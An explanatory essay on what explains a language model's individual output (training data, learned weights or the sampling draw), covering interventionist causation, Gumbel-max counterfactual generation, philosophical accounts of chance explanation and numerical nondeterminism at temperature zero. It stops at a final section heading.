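# What explains a machine's individual decision: its training data, its learned weights or the random draw

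## Where an output comes from and what it means to explain it

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a piece of text called the prompt. Developers train the program rather than write its rules by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a large body of writing well. Companies use these models to make small decisions as well as to write, and people ask why a model decided as it did. One person points to the text the model learned from, another to the computation inside it, and a third to the random number that most systems use to pick the final word. All three are causes of the output, but people disagree about which one explains a single output, and whether the explanation can lie in the machine's own process rather than in its data. Engineers face this question when they try to trace an output to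 its source. Philosophers have argued over closely related questions in the theory of causation and the debate about free will.

### From training data to one word

Suppose that a shop passes refund requests to a language model, with the instruction to reply in one word, "approve" or "refuse". A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked, and the model replies "approve". Three functions lead from the training data to that word:

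W = T(D, R)

p = M(x, W)

y = S(p, U)

D is the training data. R is the training randomness: the random starting weights, the random order of the examples, and techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The training procedure T turns D and R into the weights W. The model's computation M takes the prompt x (the shop's instruction and the customer's letter) and the weights W and produces an output distribution p, here a probability of 0.7 for "approve" and 0.3 for "refuse". The sampler S then picks the output y from p using sampling noise U, which consists of random numbers generated at that moment.

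R and U can act months apart, though they are easy to confuse. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that developers normally switch dropout off after training, so under controlled conditions computing p involves no chance.

That computation ends in a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands of words and pieces of words. A score can be any number, negative ones included. A formula named softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

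p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose "approve" scores 1.85, "refuse" scores 1.00, and everything else scores low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 6.36 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. A lower temperature favors the top-scoring word more strongly, so halving it raises "approve" to 0.85 and doubling it lowers "approve" to 0.60. The ranking never changes, but raising the temperature can make unlikely words much more likely. In a customer-service example from Hydari and Iqbal with four possible actions, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of the least likely action, denying the request, from about 0.001 to 0.079. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case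 and takes the word with the highest score, without any sampling noise.

At any other setting, the sampler lays the words' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the word whose segment contains a random number u. If "approve" covers 0 to 0.7, a draw of 0.65 gives "approve" and a draw of 0.83 gives "refuse". A deterministic algorithm generates u from a starting value called the random seed, so the same seed and the same distribution give the same word every time. The output is random only when u is not fixed.

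For a reply longer than one word, the system adds the chosen word to the text so far, computes a fresh distribution and draws again. The number of possible replies grows very fast: with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of only twenty entries. If the shop asks the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict, the probability of "approve" becomes a sum over all the lines of reasoning s that could come first:

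P(approve | x, W) = Σ_s P(s | x, W) · P(approve | x, s, W)

Nobody can compute that sum directly, so researchers estimate it by generating many complete replies, or rollouts, from the same prompt and counting how often each verdict appears.

Real machines match the middle function only approximately. A temperature of zero and a fixed seed don't guarantee identical output, though engineers commonly assume they do. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes how rounding errors shift the probabilities, and these errors vary with the order of the arithmetic and with how the hardware handles several prompts at once. A strict version of the function would be M(x, W, E), where E stands for the numerical conditions. At temperature zero, a tiny shift changes the chosen word only where two words are nearly tied for most probable, but in a long reply one changed word alters everything computed after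 it.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published form of this chain. It represents text generation as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. One function maps the text so far to a distribution, and another maps the distribution and the noise to a word. The weights are part of the definition of the first function. Questions about training require making the weights a variable, W, with D and R as its causes.

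### Causes as things one could change

Calling D or U a cause is a claim about what would happen if it were different. The philosopher James Woodward developed this idea into a theory called interventionism, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a related version. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention is a change made from outside that affects Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why this restriction is needed. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so observing a low reading raises the probability of a storm. But someone who moves the needle by hand, without regard to the pressure, breaks the link between the pressure and the reading, and doesn't change the probability of a storm.

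Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention that changes X to test its effect on Y. The intervention must control X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must affect Y only through X. A drug trial breaks this condition when the act of giving a pill makes patients feel better whatever the pill contains. The intervention must also not share a cause with Y, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A test of the refund system has to meet all four conditions. If the tester changes "cracked" to "scratched" in the letter on the same afternoon that the supplier installs a new version of the model, a change in the verdicts does not show that the word had an effect. A causal effect in this sense is always a difference between two settings of X against a stated background, which here includes the model's weights and temperature. If only the word changes and the probability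 of "approve" falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the effect of writing "cracked" instead of "scratched" is 0.3.

Critics complain that the definition is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that the definition cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but argues that one can recognise an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y, as experimenters do. The definition also counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death, whereas rival theories that require a transfer of energy from cause to effect exclude it. Likewise, if the training text contained no examples of shops turning customers down, that gap can count among the causes of a lenient verdict.

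*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) sets out the interventionist account of explanation. On this account, a minimally adequate explanation of a single event states that the cause and the effect both occurred, and adds a true general claim that changing the cause would have changed the effect in the circumstances that actually held. For example, a car accelerated because the driver pressed the pedal, even though pressing the pedal does nothing in a car with a broken linkage.

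With a sampler in the chain, the general claim can be surprisingly hard to pin down. If "approve" comes first on the line, it covers 0 to 0.7 when the letter says "cracked" but only 0 to 0.4 when it says "scratched". With the draw held at 0.65, changing the word changes the output from "approve" to "refuse", so the word made the difference. If the programmer had instead put "refuse" first, it would cover 0 to 0.3 with "cracked" and 0 to 0.6 with "scratched". A draw of 0.65 would then give "approve" both times, and the word would make no difference. Both samplers approve the same share of letters in the long run, but whether the word made a difference on this run depends on the order the programmer chose.

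Chatzi and colleagues make the general point that the output distribution alone does not determine which word a model would have produced if the prompt had been different and the noise the same. They therefore fix a particular sampler, the Gumbel-Max model, which adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the largest total. Under this sampler, a change can replace the actual word with a rival only if it lowers the actual word's odds against that rival. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same sampler for texts whose noise nobody recorded, and infers from the text what the noise could have been. It also distinguishes re-running a model after a change, which is an intervention, from asking how this very text would have read, which is a counterfactual and requires the noise as well. The choice of sampler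 is still a convention. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that Gumbel-Max always raises the counterfactual probability of the word the model actually produced. This hardly matters for claims about output probabilities, but conclusions about a single run depend partly on the sampler's design.

### Several questions in one

We can answer "Why this output?" only after we specify what we are comparing the output with. Philosophers call this alternative the contrast. A factor that is the same for the output and its contrast cannot explain why they differ.

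If two runs use the same letter and the same weights, p is also the same, so a run that ends in "approve" differs from one that ends in "refuse" only in the random draw U. Whether a chance draw explains anything is disputed. But a customer who asks "Why 'approve' rather than 'refuse'?" may instead want to know why they were approved when their neighbour was refused. The letters then differ as well, and the answer may well be the crack in the lamp.

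The random draw doesn't explain why "approve" had a probability of 0.7 rather than 0.3, because the model computes that probability before the draw. A different letter or different weights could have changed it, and the weights could have been different if the model had been trained on other data, or on the same data with different training randomness.

One can also ask why the model returns a verdict on a refund request instead of continuing the letter in the customer's voice, as a program that merely continues text might. The features of this particular letter don't explain that, since every letter gets a verdict, and neither does the random draw. The likely explanation is that developers trained the model on many examples of instructions followed by suitable replies. So someone who attributes a decision to the training data and someone who attributes it to the random draw don't necessarily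 disagree, since they may have different contrasts in mind.

The chain has a further property that bears on where an explanation should stop. Once the prompt and the weights are known, the training data make no further difference to the probability of the output:

P(y | x, W, D) = P(y | x, W)

The weights, in the standard phrase, screen off the data. An engineer who has the weights and the customer's letter can compute 0.7 without the training text, and reading it would not change the figure. An engineer who has the letter but not the weights could still learn a good deal from D. The equation holds because the data affect the output only through the weights and the prompt; if the shop's system looks up old documents and pastes them into the prompt, they are part of x. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* gives a counterfactual version, on which one factor screens off another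 from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Here, the model would have given "approve" the same 0.7 if the same weights had come about in some other way. Further along the chain, p likewise screens off both the prompt and the weights. Whether a screened-off cause still belongs in the explanation is a separate and contested question.

### What set it off, and what set it up

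Fred Dretske, a philosopher of mind, distinguished two kinds of cause that people often mix in ordinary talk. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with a thermostat that switches on the heating when the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which sets the process off. The structuring cause is the wiring that someone installed earlier between the thermostat and the heater, which explains why a drop in temperature starts the heater rather than the washing machine. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door on warm days. Someone could trace the current from the bending metal strip to the motor in complete detail and still not know why anyone connected the two. The purpose might be to cool the house, let the dog out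 or play a joke.

In the refund system, the arrival of the letter is the trigger and training corresponds to the wiring of the thermostat, but the fit is imperfect. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, defines structuring causes as events. Yet in his example of a computer mouse, the mouse's movement triggers the cursor's movement, and the structuring causes are "hardware and programming conditions". The wiring of a thermostat is a past event, whereas programming, as a condition of the computer, is present now. For a language model, the thermostat example suggests that the structuring cause is the training, and so in large part the data, while the mouse example suggests that it is the weights. Anyone using Dretske's distinction to decide between data and machine must first choose between these readings. He also did not design the distinction with a random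 draw in mind, which occurs at the moment of output, like a trigger, but does not start anything.

Dretske used the distinction to show that beliefs and desires explain behaviour even though nerves and muscles produce the movements. His model was learning by reward. A rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Some state in its brain occurs when the light is on, and training gradually gives that state control over the paw because it indicates the light. In Dretske's view, the state thereby comes to mean that the light is on, so its meaning belongs to the structuring explanation of the lever press, while biology supplies the trigger.

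*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) summarises the most widespread criticism of Dretske's account. Dretske explained why a type of inner state causes one type of movement rather than another, but his critics had asked how the meaning of a state helps to cause a particular movement on a particular occasion. Ludwig adds that, on Dretske's account, the state acquires its meaning by being given control over the movement, so its meaning comes too late to explain that control. The earlier correlation between the state and the light explains it instead. Ludwig also imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago, fully formed. We would explain what this person does by citing reasons, even though the person has no history of learning.

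These objections count against using the distinction between triggers and structure to explain a single action by how the system acquired its dispositions. Explaining one refund by appealing to training data takes the same form. The distinction itself survives the objections, and Ludwig continues to use it.

### Choosing among true causes

The letter, the weights, the training and the random draw can all have caused the refund. Interventionists have proposed tests for which of these causes make better explanations.

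*Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) defines the stability of a causal relationship as whether it continues to hold when background conditions change. Blanchard and colleagues give a medical example. Pregnancy can cause a blockage in the lungs, but only by causing a blood clot, and clots have other causes, such as smoking. The link from clot to blockage therefore holds in more circumstances than the link from pregnancy to blockage. Where A causes C only through B, and B has other possible causes, the link from B to C is typically more stable than the link from A to C. The chain from data through weights to output has this form. Identical data with a different R may yield a model that refuses the lamp, while a given set of weights returns the same 0.7 however those weights were produced.

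A claim can also be stable because it names the conditions it depends on. Blanchard and colleagues call this guidance and distinguish it from holding widely. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is false for the harmless kind of cholesterol, and naming the harmful kind corrects the claim without making it true of more patients. A claim about training data could likewise be improved by stating the training procedure and starting weights under which it holds.

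Proportionality concerns how much detail the description of a cause should include. In Yablo's standard example, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Because it had some colour" is too general, since she ignores green.

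Yablo held that something must be proportional to an effect to count as its cause at all. *Proportionality* (2021), an essay that condenses part of Woodward's book *Causation with a Human Face*, reports an objection from Shapiro and Sober. They describe a function that gives 6 for an input of 3 and also for an input of 22. It would be odd to deny that the input of 3 caused the 6 merely because 22 would have produced it too. The essay accepts the objection and makes proportionality a matter of degree. If any shade of red produces an effect, citing "scarlet" as the cause is true but leaves out that other reds work, whereas citing "some colour" implies a dependence that does not exist.

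The sampler is such a function. It is true that u being 0.65 caused "approve", but it is better to say that u being below 0.7 caused it. The weights raise the same problem on a far larger scale. A full list of them is much too specific, like "scarlet", because countless slightly different lists would have given the same verdict. "It had been trained on text" is almost as vague as "some colour". A good description lies somewhere between, perhaps that the model tends to approve claims of damage in transit. Only experiments can establish whether such a description is true of a given model.

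Franklin-Hall (2016) challenges the whole method in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, arguing that interventionism recommends explanations at too low a level of description, or at so high a level that they are almost empty. For example, "The model was in a state that favours approval" matches the verdict very well but gives the customer no useful information.

### Four answers

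A single output can be explained in several ways. One explanation is the training data. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, so the model's response to a cracked lamp comes from the text it learned from and the procedure used to train it. A second is the computation that turns this letter and these weights into a probability of 0.7, since the data have no further effect by the time the letter arrives. A third is the random draw, because with the letter and the weights held constant, only the draw determines whether the output is "approve" or "refuse".

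The remaining answer is that the explanation does not lie in any one place. Whether u fell below p depends on both numbers together, and no one can divide the result into a share for each. Current research tools fit this answer fairly well. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare methods that credit a model's output to features of the input, items in the training data or components inside the network. They find that all three families rely on the same techniques, such as removing something and measuring the change, and that they give complementary views of the same output. None of the three families gives a score to the random draw.

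## One word drawn at random

The random draw is most plausible as the explanation in the smallest case, a single sampled word. Testing that explanation requires holding the draw fixed while changing the prompt or the weights, which ordinary text generation doesn't provide a way to do.

### Turning chance into an input

The Gumbel-max sampler turns the draw into a set of numbers that one can keep and use again. It picks the word with the largest total of log-probability and noise:

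y = argmax_i (log p_i + G_i)

where p_i is the probability of word i and each G_i is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, which has P(G ≤ g) = exp(−exp(−g)). Statisticians use this distribution for extremes, such as the highest flood in a century.

A change of variables shows that this procedure picks each word with exactly its own probability. A Gumbel number is minus the logarithm of a random waiting time E, which averages 1 and has the same kind of distribution as the time a radioactive atom takes to decay. The largest value of log p_i + G_i therefore belongs to the word with the smallest E_i / p_i. It is as if each word had an alarm clock that rings after a random wait averaging 1/p_i minutes, which is two minutes for a word with a probability of 0.5 and five for a word with 0.2. The sampler outputs the word whose clock rings first. With waiting times of this kind,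 a clock's chance of ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are the probabilities, which add up to 1, so the chance is p_i.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* proves the same result by integration and gives a reason for preferring Gumbel noise to any other. In the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, applied to words, a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to every word's score and picks the word with the largest total. With more than two words, such a sampler reproduces the softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. The argument applies only to samplers of this form, and a language model can use other kinds.

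### Same noise, different prompt

Once the noise values are recorded, they and the probabilities determine the word, so one can change the probabilities and keep the noise. Chatzi and colleagues do this for text that their own program generates. Storing a noise value for every word in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory, so the program stores the internal state of the random number generator, a short list of integers, and regenerates the noise from it. Restarting from the original seed would not always work, because a changed text can have more or fewer words before the point in question, and the generator would then have reached a different number.

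In one test, researchers asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to invent census records, and kept 114 fictional people. For each person they switched the sex, left every other entry before the income unchanged, and drew the income again with the same stored noise. Most of the men would have had an equal or lower income if they had been women, and most of the women an equal or higher income if they had been men. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing medians would not have revealed the effect.

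Most texts come with no record of the noise used to sample them, so *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* works backwards from the text to the noise. A three-word vocabulary shows how. Suppose that A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the sampler draws A. With a changed prompt, the probabilities would have been 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Which word would the model have produced with the same noise?

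The logarithms of the original probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The noise must have given A the largest total, so the algorithm first draws a plausible winning total for A, say 0.50. It then draws totals for B and C from their own Gumbel distributions, restricted to values below 0.50, say 0.10 and −0.30. Subtracting the logarithms leaves noise of 1.19 for A, 1.30 for B and 1.31 for C. The intervention then replaces the old probabilities with the new ones, whose logarithms are −1.20, −1.20 and −0.92. Adding the same noise gives totals of −0.01, 0.10 and 0.39, so with this noise the model would have produced C. Other values of the noise could also have produced A, and some of them lead to A or B under the changed prompt. The algorithm therefore repeats the procedure many times, which gives a probability for each word.

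The intervention can also change the weights. The researchers edited the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, inferred the noise behind each one, and replayed it through the edited model. About 55 percent of the resulting sentences put the museum in Rome, and about 45 percent still put it in Paris. The method may account for some of the sentences that kept Paris, since noise inferred from a text containing "Paris" favours "Paris".

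Noise can be inferred even for text that no model wrote. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply the method to essays by school and university students. They infer the noise that would have led a language model to write a student's essay, then replay it with a prompt that asks for a version deserving a different score. A multiplier on the noise controls how closely the new version follows the original. Teachers they hired found the results more similar to the student's own work. The noise is used here to keep the two texts alike. When a machine did produce the text, one can also ask what that machine would have produced instead.

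### Three samplers with the same probabilities

The example with A, B and C shows how much that answer depends on the sampler. The first sampler lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, here in the order A, B, C. It drew A, so u was between 0 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely. Under the changed prompt, A covers 0 to 0.3, B covers 0.3 to 0.6 and C covers the rest. The model would therefore have said A with a probability of 0.6 (0.3 out of 0.5) and B with a probability of 0.4. It could not have said C, because C's segment starts at 0.6 and u was at most 0.5.

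If the programmer instead arranges the words in the order A, C, B, the original draw still puts u between 0 and 0.5, and A still covers the values up to 0.3. But C now covers 0.3 to 0.7, so the remaining two fifths of that range belongs to C, and none of it to B.

The alarm clocks shorten the calculation for Gumbel-max. The changed prompt lowers the rate of A's clock from 0.5 to 0.3, leaves B's unchanged and doubles C's.

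Start with A. If A rings first after the change, it also rang first before, when its own clock was faster and neither rival's clock was. A rings first after the change with a probability of 0.3, and all of these cases lie within the 0.5 in which the sampler originally drew A:

P(A stays A) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

For B, consider first how often B rings first both before and after the change. It has to beat A's clock at the faster original speed and C's clock at the faster new speed, which amounts to one race between rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4:

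P(B before and after) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.25

After the change, B rings first with a total probability of 0.3. In the remaining 0.05, B has replaced another word. That word cannot have been C, because if C beat B at its original speed, it would also beat B at double the speed. So it was A:

P(A becomes B) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

C takes what is left, 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3.

| Sampler | A | B | C |
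|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the order A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Line in the order A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The three samplers all produce A, B and C at the same rates, under both the original prompt and the changed one. Nobody could tell them apart from ordinary output, however much they collected. But "the model might have said C" is false of the first sampler and true of the other two.

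Researchers prefer Gumbel-max because a rival can replace the actual word only by gaining on it, a property called counterfactual stability. Write y for the word that actually came out, w for any other word, and p and p′ for the probabilities before and after the change. The property is:

if p′_y / p_y ≥ p′_w / p_w, then the changed output is not w.

Sampling along a line from 0 to 1 can violate this. Suppose that A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and that the sampler draws B, so u lies between 0.4 and 0.5. A new prompt raises A to 0.5 and B to 0.2. A now covers 0 to 0.5, so the output switches from B to A, although B's probability grew by a larger factor. Under Gumbel-max, the output would have remained B.

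Stability does not settle the original example, because the changed prompt made A less probable relative to both rivals. The condition therefore permits a switch to either, and all three rows of the table satisfy it. Chatzi and colleagues also report Haugh and Singal's argument that stability needs a separate justification in each application and sometimes permits the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. The guarantee also fails when the sampler considers only the most probable words, which is a common practice. The differences between samplers can be modest in practice. When Chatzi and colleagues changed one word in answers to 2,000 questions and regenerated the rest, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, both with Gumbel-max and with a line from 0 to 1, though Gumbel-max kept it closest.

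The operator's sampler therefore determines what the model would have output. If the operator's log shows that u was 0.42, then under the changed prompt a machine with the order A, B, C would have output B, and one with the order A, C, B would have output C. If nobody recorded u, the code still determines which row of the table applies. This matters to the dispute over what explains a machine's decision, because two machines with the same training data and weights can differ in what they would have output because of a few lines of code that training did not change.

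### When the same word means something else

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* objects that words may be the wrong thing to keep constant. In its example, a language model plays a text adventure by giving the number of an option. The player meets a bear in the woods, and the model answers "2", which means hiding. If the player had met a lion in the jungle instead, option 2 would have meant facing the animal, and options 1 and 3 would have been the cautious ones. Replaying the Gumbel noise raises the probability of "2" because the model gave that answer before, so a player who was cautious with the bear becomes more likely to act recklessly with the lion.

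The proposed remedy adds a label for an action's general meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous", and replays the noise at the level of the label. The method infers what noise could have produced the original label, determines which label that noise would produce in the new situation, and then samples from the actions that fit that label in proportion to the model's own probabilities. It doesn't require access to the weights. Averaged over all the noise, its answers match the model's ordinary probabilities in the new situation, as they should for any sound counterfactual method.

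This is a good objection to using word-level counterfactuals as evidence about how a model tends to behave, but it doesn't make them false. If the installed sampler attaches its noise to the digit "2", then the same noise would have favoured "2" when the lion appeared. Someone who wants to know whether the player would still have been cautious is asking about a pattern in behaviour, and has to say what counts as caution. In the method, either a human expert supplies the labels or a second language model finds them, so its answers depend on how the labels are chosen, just as word-level answers depend on the sampler.

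### Explaining an outcome that might not have happened

We can know what the same draw would have produced elsewhere without knowing whether the draw explains the word. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether anyone can explain the outcome of a chance process. Carl Hempel, whose theory dominated the subject in the mid-twentieth century, required a statistical explanation to show that the event was highly probable. By that standard, nobody can explain why the draw produced A, which had a probability of 0.5, let alone C, which had a probability of 0.2.

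Peter Railton rejected the requirement that an explanation show the event was to be expected. His example is a uranium nucleus that emits a particle during a short period in which it was very unlikely to do so. The explanation first derives from physical theory a law that gives every nucleus of this type a certain probability of decaying in a period of that length. It then states that this nucleus was of that type and concludes that it had that probability of decaying. Finally, it adds, without deriving it, that the nucleus did decay. Railton held that this account explains the decay, even though it does not make the decay expected, because it describes the mechanism that produced the decay and the probability that the mechanism would produce it.

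Railton's scheme applies to a sampled word. The weights and the prompt gave A a probability of 0.5, and the sampler drew A. If it had drawn C, which had a probability of 0.2, the explanation would have the same form, and Railton would count it as no worse. Most of the explanation is the derivation of the probability, which for a language model means showing how this prompt and these weights lead to 0.5. The explanation mentions the draw only at the end, to report its result.

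David Lewis reached a similar view from the more general theory that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. On this theory, causes can explain an event without guaranteeing it. Lewis describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Together they made the crash inevitable, or at least much more probable.

*The Explanation of Chance Events* (Percival, 1999) describes Lewis's response to the problem that if everyday events involve real chance, as physics suggests, we seem forced either to give up many ordinary explanations or to change our idea of what chance is. Lewis distinguished two kinds of question. A's causal history answers the plain question "Why did A occur?" The contrastive question "Why did A occur rather than C?" asks for something that distinguishes the actual history from the one that would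 have led to C. If the process is truly a matter of chance, the two histories are identical up to the moment of the draw, so there is no such difference to cite. Lewis therefore denied that anyone can explain why a chance process produced one outcome rather than another. Percival thinks Lewis's answer to the plain question is too comfortable, since a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in one sense, happen for no reason.

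In *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, Hitchcock (1999) calls Lewis's kind of position an untenable compromise. He argues that if one can explain an event that was not bound to happen, one can also explain why it happened rather than something else. In *The role of contrast in causal and explanatory claims*, Hitchcock's account of such contrasts is part of a probabilistic theory of causation, in which causes affect how likely their effects are.

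One can apply this idea to the three words by comparing their odds. The odds of A over C were 5 to 2 under the original prompt and would have been 3 to 4 under the changed one. The original prompt therefore favoured A, and citing it seems to partly explain why A came out rather than C. This kind of account works less well when the sampler draws the less likely word. If it had drawn C from the original prompt, it would sound wrong to say that C came out rather than A because of that prompt.

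The disagreement is about what "rather than" requires. Lewis requires a difference between what happened and what would have happened in the other case, while Hitchcock's side requires only that some factor favoured the actual outcome. Ordinary usage supports both views. A doctor may say that one patient recovered rather than died because of a drug that saves four patients in five. The fifth patient's relatives will not accept the drug's success rate as the reason that patient died while others lived.

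### Whether the seed explains the word

Lewis and Railton had physical chance in mind. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing about a uranium nucleus before it decays determines when it will decay. A seeded draw is different, because the same seed gives A every time.

Lewis's reason for rejecting the contrastive question therefore does not apply. The history that led to A and the history that would have led to C differ before the draw, because the seed was 42 in the first and would have been another number in the second. Citing the seed also meets a stricter standard of explanation, which Salmon attributes to the philosopher D. H. Mellor. On this standard, we explain an event by showing that it had to happen given the other circumstances, and A had to happen given the seed.

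Explanations in terms of probability can be useful even where the process leaves nothing to chance. *Explanation and determination* (2011) devotes a chapter to such cases, which it calls indeterministic explanations of deterministically produced events. "A had a probability of 0.5" may therefore do more than express ignorance of the seed, and the seed isn't the better explanation merely because it guarantees the word.

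One test is stability, and "Seed 42 produces A" does badly on it. If the programmer had arranged the line in the order B, C, A, a u of 0.42 would have fallen in C's segment under the original prompt. A software update that changes the generator turns seed 42 into a different u. If the model had produced one more word earlier in its reply, the sampler would have used the next number in the series. The first two changes leave the probability of A at 0.5, and this prompt and these weights still favour A over C. The third change lengthens the model's input, so it can also alter the probabilities, but that effect depends on the meaning of the extra word.

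The seed is also far too specific an explanation. If the generator accepts any 32-bit whole number, there are about 4.3 billion seeds, and roughly half of them produce A. All they have in common is that the generator turns them into values of u below 0.5. Knowing that the seed was 42 lets an engineer reproduce the output, which is useful when something has gone wrong, but it doesn't help predict the model's answer to the next prompt.

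How the operator uses the seed also matters. Suppose the shop's system restarts from seed 42 for every refund request, and this always makes u equal to 0.65, with "approve" first on the line. The system then grants a refund if the model gives "approve" a probability above 0.65, and refuses it otherwise. If one customer's letter yields 0.7 and a neighbour's yields 0.6, the difference between the letters fully explains why only one of them got a refund, because nothing else varied. The seed sets a fixed cut-off, probably without the shop knowing, and explains why it is 0.65 when a different seed might have made it 0.2.

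If the system takes a fresh seed for each request from a physical source, such as electrical noise in a chip, the seed still fixes the word, but one can ask why the seed was 42. If the noise is truly random, Lewis's answer applies to the seed, and nothing explains why the chip produced 42 rather than 43. An operator could still record the seed and replay the output exactly, so being able to replay a draw doesn't show that anything determined the seed.

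### Different words at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, where there is no draw, rounding errors can change the word. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model's calculations involve very long sums, which chips split into parts, add separately and then combine.

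Companies that run language models process several customers' requests in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the chip splits a sum, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. The last digits of a word's score may therefore depend on how many other customers sent requests at the same time. If "approve" and "refuse" are nearly tied, those digits determine the decision.

On an interventionist view, the strangers' requests are then a cause of the verdict, because without them the verdict would have been different. They are an even less stable cause than the seed, since their effect disappears if the two words are not nearly tied or if the chip type or batch size changes. The effect is also much harder to repeat. The process may be as deterministic as a seeded generator, but to run it again an engineer would need more than a single number like a seed. They would need a record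 of everything that could have affected the order of addition, including what else the server was doing.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this variation. They ask what temperature would make an ideal system, free of numerical noise, vary as much as a real system does when its temperature is set to zero. The average of this equivalent temperature over the conditions in which a system runs is its background temperature:

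T_bg = E_I [T_n(I)]

Here I stands for the conditions, such as batch size, hardware and load, and T_n(I) is the equivalent temperature under those conditions.

No ideal system is available, so the researchers used small models on their own machines as a reference. SmolLM3-3B answered 200 questions 32 times each at a range of temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. For each question, they recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. At a temperature of zero, the share was 1 for every question. They then put the same questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano 100 times each at a temperature of zero, and looked for the reference temperature with the closest pattern of shares. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (completely different patterns), the distance was 0.87 at a reference temperature of zero, 0.12 at 0.05 and 0.415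 at 0.10, so their estimate was 0.05. With a second reference model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the estimate was 0.10. They also tested three further models on 30 of the questions.

| Model tested | Estimate with SmolLM3-3B | Estimate with Llama-3.2-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

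These are pilot figures. The estimates for gpt-4.1-nano differ by a factor of two depending on the reference model, and all four tested models now have successors. The zero for claude-sonnet-4 means that each of the 30 questions got 100 identical short answers through the service used in the test. Longer answers could still vary.

At a temperature of 0.05, the random draw matters little unless the most probable words are nearly tied. If two words have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1, the less probable one would still be drawn about 11 times in 100 at 0.05. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3, it would be drawn about once in a million times. The draw is therefore unlikely to change most words, but a long reply contains many words and so many chances of a near tie. Messina and Scotta cite tests by Atil and colleagues in which the accuracy of some models varied by up to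 15 percent between runs with identical inputs and supposedly deterministic settings.

Engineers can remove the dependence on other people's requests by using batch-invariant kernels, which are versions of the basic calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Messina and Scotta report that Thinking Machines Lab greatly reduced the variation at temperature zero by switching to these kernels. On given hardware and software, the output distribution then depends again only on the prompt and the weights. The kernels also make seeds more reliable at higher temperatures, where a tiny shift in the probabilities can change the chosen word if u lies very close to the border between two words. A near tie then has the same result every time, although that result still depends on the order of addition the engineers chose.

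## An answer that turns on one word, and a rhyme chosen in advance

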